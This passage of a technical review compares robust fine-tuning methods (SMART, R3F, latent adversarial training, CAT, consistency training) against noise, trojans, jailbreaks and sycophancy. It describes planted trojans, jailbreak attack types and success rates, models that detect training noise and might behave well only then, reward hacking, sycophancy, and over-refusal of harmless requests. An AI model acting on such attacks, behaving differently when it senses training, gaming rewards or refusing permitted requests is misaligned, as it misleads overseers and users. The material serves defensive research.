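| MNLI | 91.0 / 90.8 | 91.1 / 90.9 | 91.1 / 91.1 |
| QQP | 92.2 / 92.1 | 92.4 / 91.7 | 92.4 / 92.1 |
| RTE | 87.4 / 87.4 | 92.0 / 89.5 | 88.5 / 88.4 |
| QNLI | 94.8 / 92.5 | 95.6 / 94.8 | 95.3 / 95.1 |
| MRPC | 91.1 / 89.1 | 89.2 / 83.9 | 91.6 / 91.2 |
| CoLA | 69.4 / 68.4 | 70.6 / 69.4 | 71.2 / 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.9 / 96.9 | 96.9 / 96.6 | 97.0 / 96.2 |
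| Average | 89.0 / 88.2 | 89.7 / 88.1 | 89.6 / 89.2 |

In their best runs, SMART and R3F score almost the same on average. R3F's average median is 1.1 points higher, but nearly all of this difference comes from MRPC. Without that task, the medians average 88.8 for SMART, 88.9 for R3F and 88.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. SMART's 3.5-point lead in the best runs on RTE is also weak evidence, because the RTE development set has only 277 sentence pairs and the lead amounts to about ten of them.

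*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) justifies leaving SMART out of its experiments by saying that R3F outperforms it. The table supports the weaker conclusion that R3F's random noise does about as well as SMART's adversarial search.

The "ordinary" column already includes longer training and a correction to the optimiser. These changes alone raised the average median from 86.8 to 88.2, a larger gain than R3F then added. *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang et al., 2021) likewise found that special fine-tuning methods help much less once the basic procedure is sound.

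Aghajanyan and colleagues measure computation in forward passes and count a backward pass as two. By their count, an ordinary training step takes 3, R3F takes 4, and SMART takes at least 6. But the R3F figure includes only one backward pass, and R3F needs a backward pass through both the clean and the noisy copy unless the program stops the gradient through one of them. With both, R3F takes 6, twice as much as ordinary training. The figure for SMART would also rise, because SMART updates the weights from two copies too. R3F would therefore still take less computation than SMART.

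### What the comparison leaves open

The perturbations in both methods are very small. SMART uses ε = 0.00001 with one search step, and Aghajanyan and colleagues use σ = 0.00001. For weak noise, the average symmetric divergence is about σ² · trace(G), where G is the Fisher information matrix from the earlier comparison of penalties. Even with λ = 5, trace(G) would have to be about 20 million for the noise to add 0.01 to the loss.

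Dropout may therefore explain more of R3F's effect than the noise does. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations in a network to zero during training, here 10% of them. If different activations are dropped for the clean and noisy copies, this will make their outputs differ much more than the noise will, and the penalty will mainly teach the model to be consistent under dropout. Running R3F with no noise (σ = 0) would test this.

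The benefit of SMART's search also varies by task. In tests on BERT-base, a smaller model, SMART raised RTE accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, and to 70.8% without the search penalty. It raised MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6%, but only to 84.8% without the penalty.

For a user who only wants better accuracy after fine-tuning, these results give little reason to spend compute on a search. They provide almost no evidence about robustness to attacks. Jiang and colleagues test robustness on ANLI, a fixed set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. SMART scored 57.1% on it, compared with 53.7% for ordinary RoBERTa, but nobody searched for inputs that would fool the SMART model itself. Aghajanyan and colleagues report task scores and tests of how well the model's features carry over to other tasks, but no attacks. The image experiments with PGD showed that models with equal accuracy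 can differ in robustness.

### Random and worst-case changes to hidden activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They compared latent adversarial training, which runs the worst-case search on a hidden layer instead of the input, with random perturbations of the same norm in the hidden layer and with a worst-case search on the embeddings.

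Their text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to recognise passages in which somebody gets hurt. They planted eight trojans, each a mislabelled passage repeated 250 times in the training data, and then fine-tuned the classifier on clean data with each method. They tested it on ordinary passages, on the trojans, and on passages that people had written to fool such classifiers.

The hidden-layer search gave the best results where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced, but random noise or the embedding search did better at some other points. The hidden-layer search improved the area under the trade-off curve by only about 1% over the embedding search on both robustness tests. On ImageNet, by contrast, it gave the best trade-off at every point and improved on input-level adversarial training by 68% against unfamiliar attacks. The case for using a search instead of random noise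 is therefore weaker for this text task than for images.

Casper and colleagues also found that adversarial training can make a language model with a trojan more susceptible to the trigger. This happened in some configurations with perturbations in the embeddings and in some with perturbations in a hidden layer.

A model trained with random noise in its hidden activations might learn to behave well only when it detects the noise, which signals that it is in training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added noise while models processed a chosen sentence. All eight models they tested, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, could easily tell which sentence had the noise, often with perfect accuracy. They discuss good behavior that depends on noise as a possibility rather than an observed failure, but it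 is a reason to test a noise-trained model with the noise switched off.

### Adversarial training of chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. An earlier defence, R2D2, trains models on word-level attacks, but finding one attack takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) search for attacks in the embeddings instead, which takes ten forward and ten backward passes.

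Their method, CAT, uses a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply h. The search looks for the perturbation δ that makes h most likely, with a limit on the ℓ2 norm of the change to each token's embedding. Training then minimises

−ln p(y | x + δ) + ln p(h | x + δ) + the ordinary loss on helpful conversations

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The third trains the model on helpful conversations, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. A variant called CAPO drops the helpful conversations and instead penalises large departures from the original model's probabilities.

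Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them with word-level attacks. They limited the change to each token's embedding to 5% to 10% of the average embedding size, which is far larger than the changes in SMART. R2D2 needed at least 299 times as many passes for training. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 40% of the time against an R2D2 model and 10% of the time against a CAT model of the same size. The same attack still often succeeded against two of the other models after CAT. One CAPO model resisted every attack in the main tests, but these covered only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

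Protection therefore carried over from embeddings to real words, at least for these attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a word-level attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation of this size across only four models, so the correlation is weak evidence that embedding attacks can replace word-level tests.

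Without the perturbation, CAPO didn't improve robustness. A single search step worked about as well as ten, but with a slightly larger loss of general ability. The experiments didn't include random noise of the same size, so they don't show whether the perturbation has to be a worst case.

Refusing harmless requests is the equivalent of losing clean accuracy, and standard benchmarks can miss it. Many benchmarks leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message, and a model may refuse far more often with it. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful training examples. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they asked politely. Polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests, so it had learned to react partly to the grammar. The CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer of the harmless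 requests.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, added attacks on hidden activations. They perturbed four layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 budget, and only at the prompt's token positions. As in CAT, the attack tries to produce a particular harmful reply. The table shows results for Llama3-8B. Refusal training uses the same pairs of good and bad replies without any perturbation, and the last column adds attacks on both embeddings and activations.

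| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of a gradient-guided search for added text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

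Adding attacks to training reduced every attack success rate and caused almost no extra refusals, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 2.6 points. Training took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone. On an older model, Llama2-7B, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.6% to 96.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find prompts by hand that got past the Llama3 model's defences.

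Newer methods build on the search in embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, MixAT, which adds some word-level attacks and takes about as long to run as CAT. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer to explain why training on perturbed embeddings can protect against changes to the actual input.

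### Consistency across reworded prompts

Language models sometimes fail because a prompt contains extra text that should make no difference. For example, a model may answer a question correctly, but switch to a wrong answer when the user says they prefer that answer, which is known as sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025) train models to respond to a prompt with such text added, which they call a "wrapped" prompt, as they would to the clean prompt, and compare two versions of this training.

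Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and training then raises the probability that it gives the same answer to the wrapped prompt. If the answer is sampled at random from the model's distribution, the average loss is the cross-entropy that Zheng and colleagues used for stability training, with the clean output fixed at its value before training.

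Activation consistency training (ACT) instead minimises the squared distance between the hidden activations for the two prompts, averaged over all layers. It compares activations only at the tokens both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable.

Consistency training across prompts thus uses a loss related to that of stability training, but it replaces random noise with wrappers that people design, which can be much longer than the request itself. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. This makes the examples more like successful attacks than random draws, although training doesn't search for new ones as the model changes. BCT and ACT have no label loss on the clean prompt, so they don't correct a bad answer to it.

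Both versions reduced sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT, and its MMLU score rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2% after BCT and 86.7% after ACT, but its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 89.1% after BCT and 87.8% after ACT.

The two versions differed much more on jailbreaks. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreak prompts and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same pairs but also pushes the model away from its bad answer.

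| Training | Jailbreaks: ClearHarm | Jailbreaks: WildguardTest | Harmless answered: XSTest | Harmless answered: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model refused rose from 2% to 27%. ACT caused few extra refusals on WildJailbreak but stopped far fewer jailbreaks. The two sets of harmless requests are small, with 86 and 105 requests, and all the requests were chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such requests with helpful answers would reduce the refusals. The trade-off was milder on Gemma 3 27B, where BCT cut the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm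 from 76.4% to 11.0% and lowered the share of WildJailbreak requests answered from 97.1% to 89.4%.

The jailbreak figures come from fixed sets of prompts, including some types of jailbreak not used in training. They are good evidence of protection against known jailbreaks and similar ones, but an attacker who searches for prompts that work on the trained model could succeed more often.

A model's outputs can match without its activations matching. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers to the two prompts agree while moving their activations further apart. Copying the clean activations directly into a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy from 49% to 86%, but training with ACT reached only 64%. ACT's results may therefore be weak because it is hard to train the activations to match, rather than because matching them doesn't help.

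Consistency training can therefore preserve bad behaviour. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by training only on jailbreak pairs where the clean answer was safe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that several consistency methods reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy. It suggests this is because reward hacking varies from case to case, while agreeing with the user is a strategy a model can follow consistently. The increase in sycophancy need not contradict the results of Irpan and colleagues, whose target answers came from prompts without the user's opinion. The 2026 paper recommends safety tests after any consistency training, and for sycophancy those tests need to compare answers with the truth as well as with each other.
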